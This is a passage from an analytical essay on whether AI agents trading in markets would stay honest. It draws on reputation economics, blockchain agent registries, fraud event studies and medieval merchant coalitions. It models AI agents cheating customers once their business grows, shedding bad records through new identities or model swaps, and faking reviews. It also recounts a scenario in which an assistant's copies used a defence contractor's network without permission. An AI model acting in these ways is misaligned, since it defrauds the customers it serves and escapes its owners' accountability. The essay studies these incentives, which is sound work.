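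A seller that cares only about how far its profit exceeds its rival's does best by making 6 units, whatever the rival makes. A profit-maximising rival that knows this makes 3, so the first seller earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The outputs, profits and price are the same as when the first seller put a weight of one third on customers' surplus. The two kinds of seller get different results only when each faces another of its own kind. Two sellers with a weight of one third earn 8.8 each, while two that care only about beating each other's profit make 6 units each, drive the price to zero and earn nothing.

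Even real concern for customers can keep competitors out. Suppose one firm has a market to itself and a newcomer would have to spend 10 to enter. If the incumbent keeps maximising profit, the newcomer enters and the incumbent's profit falls from 36 to 16. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's formulas imply that a publicly known weight of about 0.32 on customers' surplus is enough to deter the newcomer, which could no longer recover its 10. The incumbent then earns about 34.7. Its customers get 7.1 units, fewer than the 8 they would have got from two competing profit-maximisers.

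Kind sellers clearly do better than spiteful ones when their products are complements, such as coffee grinders and coffee beans, so that selling more of one raises demand for the other. Suppose each seller's price is 12 minus its own output plus half the other's. Two profit-maximisers make 8 units each and earn 64 each. If both care enough about customers to make 9, they earn 67.5 each. If both are spiteful and cut output to 6 to hurt each other, they earn 54 each.

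Honesty plays no part in these markets, because the sellers make no promises and buyers can see what they are getting. A moral agent that kept its word and avoided harm, but did not especially want customers to get more for less, would make 4 units and earn 16 against an identical rival, just as a profit-maximiser would.

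## Whether an AI agent can shed a bad reputation

A bad reputation hurts a seller only while buyers can connect it to that seller. If a reseller has lied to dozens of customers but can open a new account tomorrow, its bad reviews do it very little harm. Dropping a name with a bad record and returning to the market under a new one is an identity reset. Klein and Leffler's model assumes that sellers can't do this. The coffee grinder calculation made the same assumption, since everyone who heard of the seller's dishonesty could still recognise the seller.

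### Why traders distrust newcomers

The problem is older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) studies online markets in which anyone can get a new name for free. If traders welcome newcomers, a cheat can keep returning under new names. To prevent this, traders have to treat newcomers badly enough that starting over isn't worthwhile. For example, when people traded cards for the game Magic online, a trader without a record had to send his card first and hope to get one back.

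The standard prisoner's dilemma shows how badly newcomers must be treated to deter traders from shedding a bad reputation. Suppose traders meet at random, everyone can see the record behind each name, and newcomers replace a tenth of the traders after each round. Established traders cooperate with each other but cheat newcomers 77 per cent of the time, and newcomers accept this. A newcomer's average payoff is then 0.93 in its first round, compared with 3.15 for an established trader.

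An established trader gains 2 by cheating another. If it then returns under a new name, it earns 2.22 less in the next round than it would have under the old one. It has a 90 per cent chance of still trading by then, so its expected loss is also 2. Cheating is therefore no longer profitable, but it would be again if newcomers were treated any better.

These dues fall on honest newcomers too, because other traders can't tell a moral agent that has just entered the market from a cheat that has just changed its name. The moral agent therefore has to start at a loss, like the new seller in Shapiro's model that sold $30 grinders for $10. Established traders gain only part of what newcomers lose, because a meeting in which one side cheats produces a total payoff of 5 instead of 6. In Friedman and Resnick's own version of the game, which has different payoffs, this waste is about 5 per cent of the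 gains from trade when a tenth of traders leave each round.

Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats, then punishing all newcomers for a while, works in a small market where nobody makes mistakes. In a large market, somebody presses the wrong key or loses a connection in almost every round, so newcomers would almost always be under suspicion. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions no stable arrangement does noticeably better than making every newcomer accept poor treatment at first.

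An entry fee can replace the dues without any cheating, but a fee high enough to deter a rich trader may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick preferred names that each person can get only once per marketplace. An intermediary would check who each trader is before issuing a name, using encryption so that it never learns which name went to whom. A trader who refused such a name would show that it wanted to be able to disappear. Because the scheme limits names per person, it works only if there is a person behind each trader to count.

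### What counts as one agent

AI agents are much harder to count than people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models and services, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI investigates three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

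The three authors distinguish between "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a human, and "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. A reputation system needs some of both, because customers have to know which agent to avoid, and the loss of their business has to affect someone who can change how the agent behaves.

An owner can rename an agent or put a different agent behind an existing name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that both cloned and "model-swapped" agents could evade reputation systems. A reseller could earn excellent ratings with a careful model, then replace it with a cheaper, less honest one while customers kept trusting the name. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, therefore keeps separate records for the model family, version, software around the model and operator.

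Copying can also make a bad reputation harder to escape. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* that buyers already judge models by test scores and word of mouth, and that an agent can do many jobs at once by running copies of itself. If buyers judge all copies of a model together, one copy's lie can lose business for all the others.

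Suppose 1,000 owners each run a copy of the same model, and news of one agent's false excuse over a $40 refund would cost each owner $1 in future profit. The group would lose $1,000, but the owner whose agent lied would lose only $1. A shared reputation therefore gives the model's developer, whose sales depend on all the copies, far more reason to prevent lying than it gives any single owner. The owner can also switch to another model and leave the bad reputation behind.

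### When more business means more temptation

In the models so far, a good reputation is only something to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that it also gives an agent more to steal, because people entrust more money to agents with good records.

In the model, an agent's business depends on its average rating and on how much evidence supports that rating, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the baseline, business is the square root of their product, so an agent with a perfect rating but only a quarter of a full record gets half the maximum business. The agent can either work honestly for a fee or cheat once, take much of what it is handling, and start again.

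The reseller that sells restaurant equipment on commission fits this description. Suppose that with the best possible reputation it would handle $100,000 of other people's sales a month.

| | Baseline value | For the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of current business it can take by cheating | 0.7 | Up to $70,000, once |
| Honest fee, as a share of business | 0.06 | Up to $6,000 a month |
| Re-entry cost, as a share of maximum business | 0.05 | $5,000 |
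| Reset state: business after starting again, as a share of the maximum | 0.01 | $1,000 a month |

The last quantity is the discount factor, for which the authors try several values.

The sums are simplest in the limit where reputation changes extremely slowly. An honest agent then keeps the business it has, and one that starts again stays near the bottom. Take a reseller with $60,000 of business a month, a discount factor of 0.90 and no deposit at stake:

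1. If it stays honest, it earns $3,600 a month, starting now. That income is worth $36,000 today.
2. If it cheats, it takes $42,000 and pays $5,000 to re-enter. It then earns $60 a month as a beginner, which is worth another $540 today. The total is $37,540.

So the agent cheats. With $40,000 of business, it would stay honest, because honesty would be worth $24,000 and cheating $23,540. Honesty and cheating are worth the same at $44,600, or about 45 per cent of the maximum.

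| Monthly business | Honesty, at 0.90 | Cheating, at 0.90 | Honesty, at 0.95 | Cheating, at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $9,540 | $24,000 | $10,140 |
| $40,000 | $24,000 | $23,540 | $48,000 | $24,140 |
| $60,000 | $36,000 | $37,540 | $72,000 | $38,140 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 | $120,000 | $66,140 |

At 0.95 the reseller never cheats, however large it becomes. The difference lies in what one more dollar of monthly business is worth. A cheat gets 70 cents of it once. An honest agent gets 6 cents every month, which is worth 60 cents at a discount factor of 0.90 and $1.20 at 0.95. Temptation therefore grows with reputation whenever

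0.7 × (1 − discount factor) > 0.06

which means a discount factor below about 0.914.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.90 can thus have a spotless record until the month it takes everything, and its customers are safest while it is small. Customers in the model look only at the record, so they do not foresee this. If they foresaw it, they would trust an unconstrained reseller with no more than $44,600 a month, but could trust one they knew to be moral with the full $100,000. The extra business would earn the moral reseller about $3,300 a month in fees.

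The result for 0.95 depends on how much it costs to start again. If re-entry were free, a beginner would do better stealing $700 every month under a new name than earning $60 honestly. Any reseller with less than about $26,600 of business would then cheat, even at 0.95. Cheating is also more profitable for an owner who runs several names at once. If half the business of a discredited name moved to a spare one, cheating at full size would be worth $122,000, slightly more than honesty.

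Customers can reduce the temptation to steal by leaving less money with the agent. If the reseller had to hand over its takings every day instead of every month, it could steal at most about $2,300 at a time but would still risk the same future fees, so even the less patient reseller would stay honest.

An agent that cheats does not always want a new name, because if the theft adds just one bad score to a long record, it may keep most of its business under the old name. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model, they found that cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations if the agent had to start again than if it could keep its record. Their slow-change results were accurate when each new rating moved the average by about a tenth of 1 per cent, and less accurate when each rating counted for more. The claim that an agent at 0.95 never cheats is therefore reliable only for reputations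 that change very slowly.

### Deposits

A market can also require the agent to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it cheats. Suppose the reseller has to put up 8 per cent of its current business, or $8,000 at full size, and that locking up the money costs it 3 per cent a month in lost earnings. At a discount factor of 0.90, cheating at full size is now worth about $57,500 and honesty $57,600. The reseller stays honest at every size. A deposit of $8,000 can protect $70,000 because the agent would also lose future fees by cheating, and the deposit only has to cover what those fees don't.

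Honest agents also bear the cost of the deposit, which takes $240 of the reseller's $6,000 monthly fee. The deposit may also make their work worse. Gatta and colleagues proved that, for agents that always stay honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and can reduce it, because extra business becomes less profitable. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

Deposits are least useful when locking up money is expensive. A cheat loses each dollar of deposit once, while an honest agent pays a little every month to keep it locked up. At a discount factor of 0.95, those payments add up to more than a dollar if they are above 5 cents a month. A larger deposit can then make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-change limit, though, it never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the monthly cost stays below the 6-cent fee.

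Someone also has to decide when an agent has cheated. Friedman and Resnick noted that a forfeitable bond, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority. If the restaurant owner cannot find out what her ovens sold for, the authority may not be able to either. If the authority can find out, the moral agent loses its advantage, as it would if a payment service reported every price, and it still has to pay the deposit.

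### What the new standards record

Several technical standards now let agents identify themselves, pay each other and collect ratings. Most use blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can open a blockchain account, called a wallet, without giving a name. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to September 2026, describes most of these standards, and Gatta and colleagues add the escrow proposal.

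| Standard | What it does | Link to a liable person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent card | Describes an agent to other agents | Names a provider, but does not hold it responsible |
| x402 (May 2025) | Lets software pay for a service at the moment it requests it | None; the money comes from a wallet |
| ERC-8004 (in use since January 2026) | Registers agents and stores ratings of them | None; a wallet owns the registration |
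| ERC-8183 (proposed February 2026) | Holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work | None, but the client can get a refund |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Limits what an agent may spend for its user | Records the user's authorisation |

ERC-8004 comes closest to a reputation system. It gives each agent a token with a permanent number, and other wallets can attach ratings to that number. But the owner can sell the token, and the ratings go with it, so a dishonest owner can drop a badly rated token and buy a well-rated one. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but these were not yet running on the three main blockchains in May 2026.

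Escrow under ERC-8183 does not depend on anyone's reputation, because a provider that fails to deliver is not paid. Like other outside checks, it does little about hidden defects or bad advice, and it works only if the evaluator is honest.

Other proposals would tie an agent's record to a person. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should combine its operator, software version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AIs run and identifiable humans own, so that its actions can be traced to someone who may be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every copy of an agent under a responsible legal person, but concedes that this cannot stop people from running copies of downloadable models outside the system.

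### Ratings for a quarter of a cent

Early data on ERC-8004 show that an open rating system can be worth little. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* About 173,000 agents were registered, but only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that listed any service.

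Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another wallet. On each blockchain, the median agent with ratings on a 100-point scale needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90. Submitting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

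A rival can ruin an honest agent's reputation just as easily. The system accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single score of about −155,000 would pull the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. The standard warns against relying on a plain average of all ratings and leaves it to others to build better scores. Those would require a system of trusted reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found did not yet exist.

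They also looked for fake reviewers by checking which wallets had received their first money from the same source. This flagged 74 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 91 per cent on Base. The test is rough because unrelated people can share a source of funds. But without the ratings from flagged reviewers, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have had none.

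The number of ratings has grown since then, but they still come from few sources. By 1 September 2026, Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations and 505,567 ratings on 16 blockchains. Only 21,872 addresses had written those ratings, and a single address had written all the ratings on the Gnosis blockchain.

In such a system a dishonest agent hardly needs to reset its identity, because it can outweigh its bad ratings with fake good ones. A moral agent, which would not fake reviews, may end up with a worse record than a dishonest competitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest accepting only ratings that come with proof of payment, using medians instead of averages, and giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more.

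Requiring reviewers to prove they paid would help less if owners can pay themselves. Shen and colleagues found $103,687 of x402 payments on Base on one day in December 2025. At least 42 per cent of that was the same money counted again as it passed from wallet to wallet. Owners would find it harder to fake reviews on a platform that verifies sellers' identities and checks that reviewers are real customers.

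The sums at stake have been tiny so far. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents, and their study does not show that anyone lost money by trusting a false rating. The records show that reputations in these registries are cheap to fake, but they do not yet show how agents would behave if a good reputation brought in $100,000 a month.

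## How heavily markets punish dishonest firms

Ordinary companies have far more to lose from a bad reputation than the agents in the blockchain registries. Economists have spent decades estimating what happens to these companies when their dishonesty is exposed, and there are also rough estimates of how likely exposure is. Whether a far-sighted profit-maximiser stays honest depends on both.

### Separating lost trust from fines

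When news of a company's misconduct comes out, its share price usually falls. Part of the fall reflects fines and lawsuits, which would cost the company money even if everyone still trusted it. Economists isolate the rest with an event study:

1. They find the day on which the news came out and measure how far the share price moved.
2. They subtract the movement that the wider market would explain, and convert what is left into dollars.
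3. They subtract the fines and settlements that the company eventually paid, assuming that investors guessed these correctly on average.
4. They call the remainder the reputational loss. It represents the profit that investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer it worse terms.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, used this method on the 585 cases from 1978 to 2002 in which US authorities pursued companies for misstating their accounts.

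False accounts require one more subtraction, because they had inflated the share price. Suppose investors would value a company at $150 million if they knew the truth, but value it at $165 million because it has exaggerated its assets. When the truth comes out, its market value falls by $15 million even if nobody thinks any worse of the company. The researchers estimated this correction from the assets each company later wrote off.

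The actual losses were much larger than the correction. For each dollar of false value, companies on average lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to their reputations. At these rates, the company in the example would fall from $165 million to about $104 million, while an honest company with the same assets would still be worth $150 million.

The 384 companies with full data lost $152.5 billion in total. Damage to their reputations accounted for two-thirds of this, about 7.5 times as much as fines and shareholder lawsuits combined. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies.

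A few companies with very large losses dominate these totals. The average loss was $397 million, while the median was $21 million. *Fraud Power Laws*, a more recent study, reports a similar imbalance in misstatements that raise reported income, with the largest fifth making up 92 per cent of the total amount. But reputational damage mattered in ordinary cases too. The median company paid no legal penalty, and when Karpoff and colleagues used medians instead of averages, reputational damage made up 92 per cent of the loss.

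The name "reputational loss" is slightly misleading because the figure is a remainder. It also includes the time managers spend on the investigation, the cost of new controls, and any error in the other steps. The researchers generally chose methods that would understate it. For example, they counted only the days with identifiable news, although about a third of the companies went bankrupt during the study period.

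### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

American enforcement cases usually become public in stages over several years, so researchers have to add up several share price falls and hope that little information leaked between announcements. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying British cases. The Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange then normally announced a case only when it was over, and gave the size of the fine in the same statement.

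The researchers started with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011. They kept the 40 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries and had no earlier leak or other news that could distort the result. They then measured the change in share value over three days and compared companies that had wronged their own customers or investors with those that had wronged others.

| Average, as a share of the company's market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to outsiders (14 cases) |
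|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −2.62 per cent | +0.24 per cent |
| Fine | 0.13 per cent | 0.19 per cent |
| Compensation | 0.18 per cent | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 per cent | None (a gain of 0.43 per cent, which could be chance) |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41 per cent of market value. That is about nine times the average fine, which is the ratio people usually quote, but only about five times the fine and compensation combined.

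The figures in the first column could reflect lost profits as well as lost trust, because a company's shares should fall when it has to stop a lucrative practice, even if nobody trusts it less. But Armour and colleagues found that reputational losses were no larger where the misconduct had clearly raised profits, as with mis-selling, than where it had not, as with careless handling of customers' data. They also cite a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included milder cases.

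The second column would be weak evidence by itself, because half of its 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly. Investors may have thought these trivial regardless of who the victims were.

Pollution is a better test, because it can seriously harm people who have never bought from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell significantly, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known fines for 148 of them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result on the original data. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share value and again no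 significant reputational loss on average.

The reseller of kitchen equipment shows why the two kinds of harm might have such different effects. Suppose it saves $500 by dumping broken refrigerators beside a river. The restaurants that buy its ovens still get what they paid for, so they have no reason to expect worse service in future. The people who live by the river may be furious, but they aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Some restaurants might leave on principle, as Frank's argument about responsible firms predicts. If any customers of real polluters did the same, too few did to make a clear difference to share prices.

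This leaves the law to impose most of the punishment when the victims are outsiders. Armour, Mayer and Polo therefore argued in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers or investors. In their sample, companies that had harmed outsiders paid less in total, 0.19 per cent of market value compared with 0.31 per cent. They note that banks later faced far larger penalties for misconduct involving foreign exchange and LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

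### Shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Investors can also avoid a company because they disapprove of its business, even if it hasn't deceived anyone. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2009) studied American companies that sold tobacco, alcohol and gambling. Institutions sensitive to public opinion, such as pension funds, held fewer of these shares than other investors did, and the shares earned higher returns than comparable ones.

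A company pays more to raise money when investors demand a higher return. Suppose a share pays $8 a year forever. If investors want a return of 8 per cent, it sells for $100. If many investors refuse to hold it, and the remaining buyers can therefore demand 10 per cent, it sells for $80, and the company raises a fifth less money from each new share.

The boycott makes the company somewhat poorer, but it gives amoral investors an advantage over moral ones. An amoral investor gets the same $8 a year for $80 instead of $100. An investing agent that cared only about profit would buy these shares because others' refusal to buy them had lowered the price. Some of the extra return may compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits, which tobacco companies in particular have faced.

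### What a good record earns on eBay

Share prices reflect investors' forecasts of how customers will react. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) observed customers directly. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay under a name with more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. For the experiment, he also opened seven accounts under new names. He paired similar lots and sold one from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one.

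In 198 pairs, the established name sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new names sold 56 per cent. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller. This estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero.

Earlier researchers had compared existing eBay sellers. Several found no price premium for positive ratings, while a study of golf club sales found a premium of more than 10 per cent for sellers with over 675 positive ratings. Such comparisons can mislead because experienced sellers may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster. In the experiment, the same man wrote the descriptions and answered the questions under every seller name.

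On a $15 lot, the premium comes to about $1.20. If Swanson saved $6 by sending worse cards than he had described, and lost his premium as a result, he would lose that $6 over his next five sales. He listed dozens of items a week, so within days a lost reputation would have cost him more than he gained.

But a seller might not lose its reputation by cheating once. In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers and left each one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair sold by a seller with complaints and the other by a seller without. The complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers were willing to pay.

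Buyers had good reason to care about those complaints. In earlier eBay data, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings and a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 per cent of sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for those who already had one such rating. Perhaps buyers in the experiment missed the complaints, since the auction page showed only a net score and they had to click on it to see more.

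For sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one earlier complaint did not predict further trouble. Buyers can therefore reasonably overlook a single complaint about a large seller, but this would also let such a seller cheat occasionally with almost no penalty. Buyers pay the 8 per cent premium for a good record, which a far-sighted profit-maximiser can build as well as a moral agent.

### The frauds that nobody finds

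Event studies include only companies that got caught. If most cheats escape, even a very large average penalty for those caught may not deter cheating.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many dishonest firms escape detection. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies when the fraud at one of its clients, Enron, came to light in late 2001. New auditors, journalists and investors betting on falling share prices then had strong reasons to search the accounts of every former Andersen client.

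The estimate rests on the assumptions that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their existing frauds. In that case, the rate of exposed fraud among them is the true rate for all companies. If, say, 6 per cent of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, compared with 2 per cent of other companies, then only one fraud in three normally comes to light.

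The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimated that between 29 and 52 per cent of frauds are normally detected, depending on how fraud is defined. Their best estimate was 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. This is an upper limit, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. To test the assumption about Andersen's clients, they compared the two groups again for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference.

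On these figures, about 10 per cent of large public companies commit fraud in an average year. ("Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since almost all such cases settle before a court can rule on anyone's intent.)

If only one fraud in three comes to light, a company that gains $1 from each fraud loses money on average only if exposure costs it more than $3. According to Karpoff, Lee and Martin, an exposed company loses $4.08 for each dollar of false value, counting the dollar itself. If reputation did not matter, it would lose only $1.36. In the table, the dollar of false value counts as the company's gain.

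| Chance of exposure | Loss needed to deter, per dollar gained | Average result of a $1 fraud | The same, if reputation did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2 | Loses $1.04 | Gains 32 cents |
| 1 in 3 | $3 | Loses 36 cents | Gains 55 cents |
| 1 in 4 | $4 | Loses 2 cents | Gains 66 cents |
| 1 in 5 | $5 | Gains 18 cents | Gains 73 cents |

Without the reputational loss, fraud would be profitable in every row. With it, fraud becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure exceeds about 24.5 per cent, very close to the bottom of Dyck and colleagues' range. Market punishment therefore seems heavy enough to make the average accounting fraud unprofitable, but only by a small margin.

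The calculation may make fraud look too profitable, because a gain in share price is not the same as cash, and hiding a fraud is expensive. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that covering up an undetected fraud costs a company 11 per cent of its equity value, compared with 25 per cent for a detected fraud. If so, many frauds hurt the company even when nobody finds out. A manager who owns few of its shares may commit them anyway to earn a bonus or keep his job. An AI agent working for its owner's long-run profit would have no such motive, though an agent rewarded for this quarter's sales might behave much like the manager.

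Average detection rates understate how much a careful cheat could gain. A rate of one in three may combine clumsy frauds that almost always come to light with clever ones that almost never do. An unconstrained agent that could tell them apart would commit only the clever ones. If a fraud had a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the loss from being caught would have to be 20 times the gain to offset it.

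When the harm falls on outsiders, the fine usually has to provide all the deterrence. If the reseller has a one-in-three chance of being caught dumping its refrigerators, a fine equal to the $500 it saved costs it only $167 on average. The fine would have to be more than $1,500 to make dumping unprofitable.

### Victims who do not leave

Victims do not always act, even when they know who cheated them. For *Why Be Honest If Honesty Doesn't Pay*, Bhide and Stevenson (1990) interviewed business people, hoping to confirm that honesty is the best policy. They concluded instead that punishment for treachery is "neither swift nor sure".

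One reason was the stores' power over their suppliers. One supplier described billing a department store $55,000 and receiving $38,000, after deductions for lateness, freight and breaches of the shipping instructions. Suppliers put up with this because the stores were too important to lose as customers, and other suppliers were waiting to replace them.

Sometimes the victims could not tell whether they had been cheated. One man bought a company because of the seller's glowing account of its technology, and the business then declined. The seller later bought it back with much of his own money and could not revive it either, so he may have believed what he said.

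Revenge also takes time that people would rather spend on the next deal. Most interviewees preferred to drop a dishonest partner quietly, and some went back to the same partner months or years later.

Bhide and Stevenson selected these stories, so the stories cannot show how often cheating pays. At least one is also weaker evidence than it seems. Philippe Kahn, the founder of the software company Borland, filled his office with hired extras to convince a magazine's salesman that the company was thriving, and got his first big advertisement on credit. The advertisement brought in $150,000 of sales. Borland later had a large advertising budget, which gave magazines a strong reason to forgive him. But interviews can pick up small betrayals that event studies miss, such as a shop underpaying a supplier, because regulators don't announce them.

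Bhide and Stevenson found that most business people keep their word anyway, because they think it is right and want to respect themselves. If so, the honesty of human markets is poor evidence of how profitable honesty is, because some of that honesty comes from traders' own values and would disappear if agents without those values took over the trading.

Together, the share-price studies and the interviews suggest that markets punish a firm when the people it cheated know what happened and can afford to take their business elsewhere. Pollution victims usually do no business with the polluter, and the department stores' suppliers could not afford to leave. One interviewee described an investment bank that had been the only source of finance for certain deals and regularly changed the terms just before closing. Clients put up with this while they had no choice, but left at the first opportunity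 when the bank ran into legal problems and other lenders appeared.

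## Whether competition and institutions favour honest traders

Medieval merchants had no share prices or online ratings, but they found ways to help victims of cheating warn others and to give those others a reason to act. Competition may also help honest sellers, because cheated customers can go elsewhere, but it also helps sellers that cut their costs by harming people who are not their customers.

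### Merchants who shunned cheats

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants called the Maghribi traders did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a long voyage by sending his goods to an agent in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, as the reseller could with the restaurant owner's ovens.

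Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied letters and other documents that had survived in a Cairo synagogue. He concluded that the merchants kept their agents honest through a "coalition", which worked roughly as follows:

1. Members hired only other members as agents.
2. They wrote to each other about how agents behaved.
3. If an agent cheated one member, no other member would hire him.
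4. If a known cheat sent out goods of his own, agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

Greif argues that a merchant in Sicily would turn down a capable agent who had robbed someone in Egypt because a known cheat has less to lose by cheating again, so the merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. This explanation does not require the merchant to feel loyal to the victim, or the cheat to be more dishonest than other people.

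Suppose an agent could steal $100 in any year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each year there is also a 20 per cent chance that his job ends for a reason unrelated to his conduct, such as the merchant's bankruptcy. An agent with a clean record would find another merchant at once, so a wage of $10 a year is worth $100 to him today, which is just enough to keep him honest. A known cheat expects never to work again once this job ends. Each year's wage is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as much to him as the previous year's, and he would need $28 a year to stay honest. The merchant in Sicily saves $18 a year by hiring an agent with a clean record instead.

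The boycott works only if merchants expect one another to join it. If they think only the victim will react, a known cheat can find work as easily as anyone else. He then has as much to lose by cheating again as an honest agent would, so other merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif argued that merchants in twelfth-century Genoa expected only the victim to react and relied more on courts.

Maghribi agents often had their own money at stake too. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, reported that 71 per cent of them worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa. Others could therefore punish a suspected cheat by refusing to pay what they owed him. One Tunisian trader complained that people had refused to pay him after a merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale.

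### How much the courts did

Edwards and Ogilvie denied in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008) that any such coalition had existed. They pointed out that Maghribi traders formed legal partnerships, took disputes to Jewish courts and could turn to the Muslim authorities if those courts failed them. They also argued that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work.

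One of these examples concerned Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abun after hearing that he had embezzled another Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie took a reference to a "court" in one of Abun's letters to mean a court of law. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. He also found at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over an agent's conduct in all the sources his critics cited, although the two leading traders in the documents had more than 550 associates. In one of the four, a merchant waited about ten years before trying to sue a partner who had been avoiding him.

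A small number of lawsuits does not settle the question, because agents may have behaved well out of fear of the courts. Greif accepts this point, but adds that Jewish courts had few penalties of their own and struggled to reach agents who moved abroad. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some traders had formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. The two sides are therefore closer than the tone of their dispute suggests. An agent's reputation among merchants other than the one he cheated evidently mattered, but it is less certain how much the courts added.

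Neither account depends on the traders having a conscience. Greif notes that in the four lawsuits the agents seem to have cheated when it was especially profitable. One of them was carrying a very large sum and apparently planned to leave trade for alchemy. A far-sighted profit-maximiser would also cheat at such a moment, when it no longer needed its reputation as a trader.

### Judges who kept a record

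Letters between acquaintances are less useful in a large market, where a merchant may meet a partner once and know nobody who has dealt with him before. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a judge could solve this problem without any police. Their model was inspired partly by the fairs of Champagne, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. It has six steps:

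1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade honestly if both have asked and both are clear. Otherwise they cheat each other, which amounts to not trading.
3. A trader who asked in the first step and was then cheated can appeal to the judge, at a cost.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay.
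6. The judge records any unpaid award and reports it to future partners who ask.

At every stage, traders help the community by pursuing their own interests. They ask about their partners because, if they didn't, they would be unable to appeal and their partners would cheat them. Victims appeal because the award is worth more than the appeal costs. Cheats pay the award because they would lose their honest trade if they refused.

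Suppose an inquiry costs 0.5 in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A trader in good standing then earns 2.5 a round, while one with an unpaid judgment earns 1. Cheating brings an immediate gain of 2, so the award must be at least 2 to deter it. But if the award is too large, the cheat will refuse to pay and give up honest trade. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 1.5 in every later round is equivalent to losing 13.5 today, so the award must not exceed 13.5.

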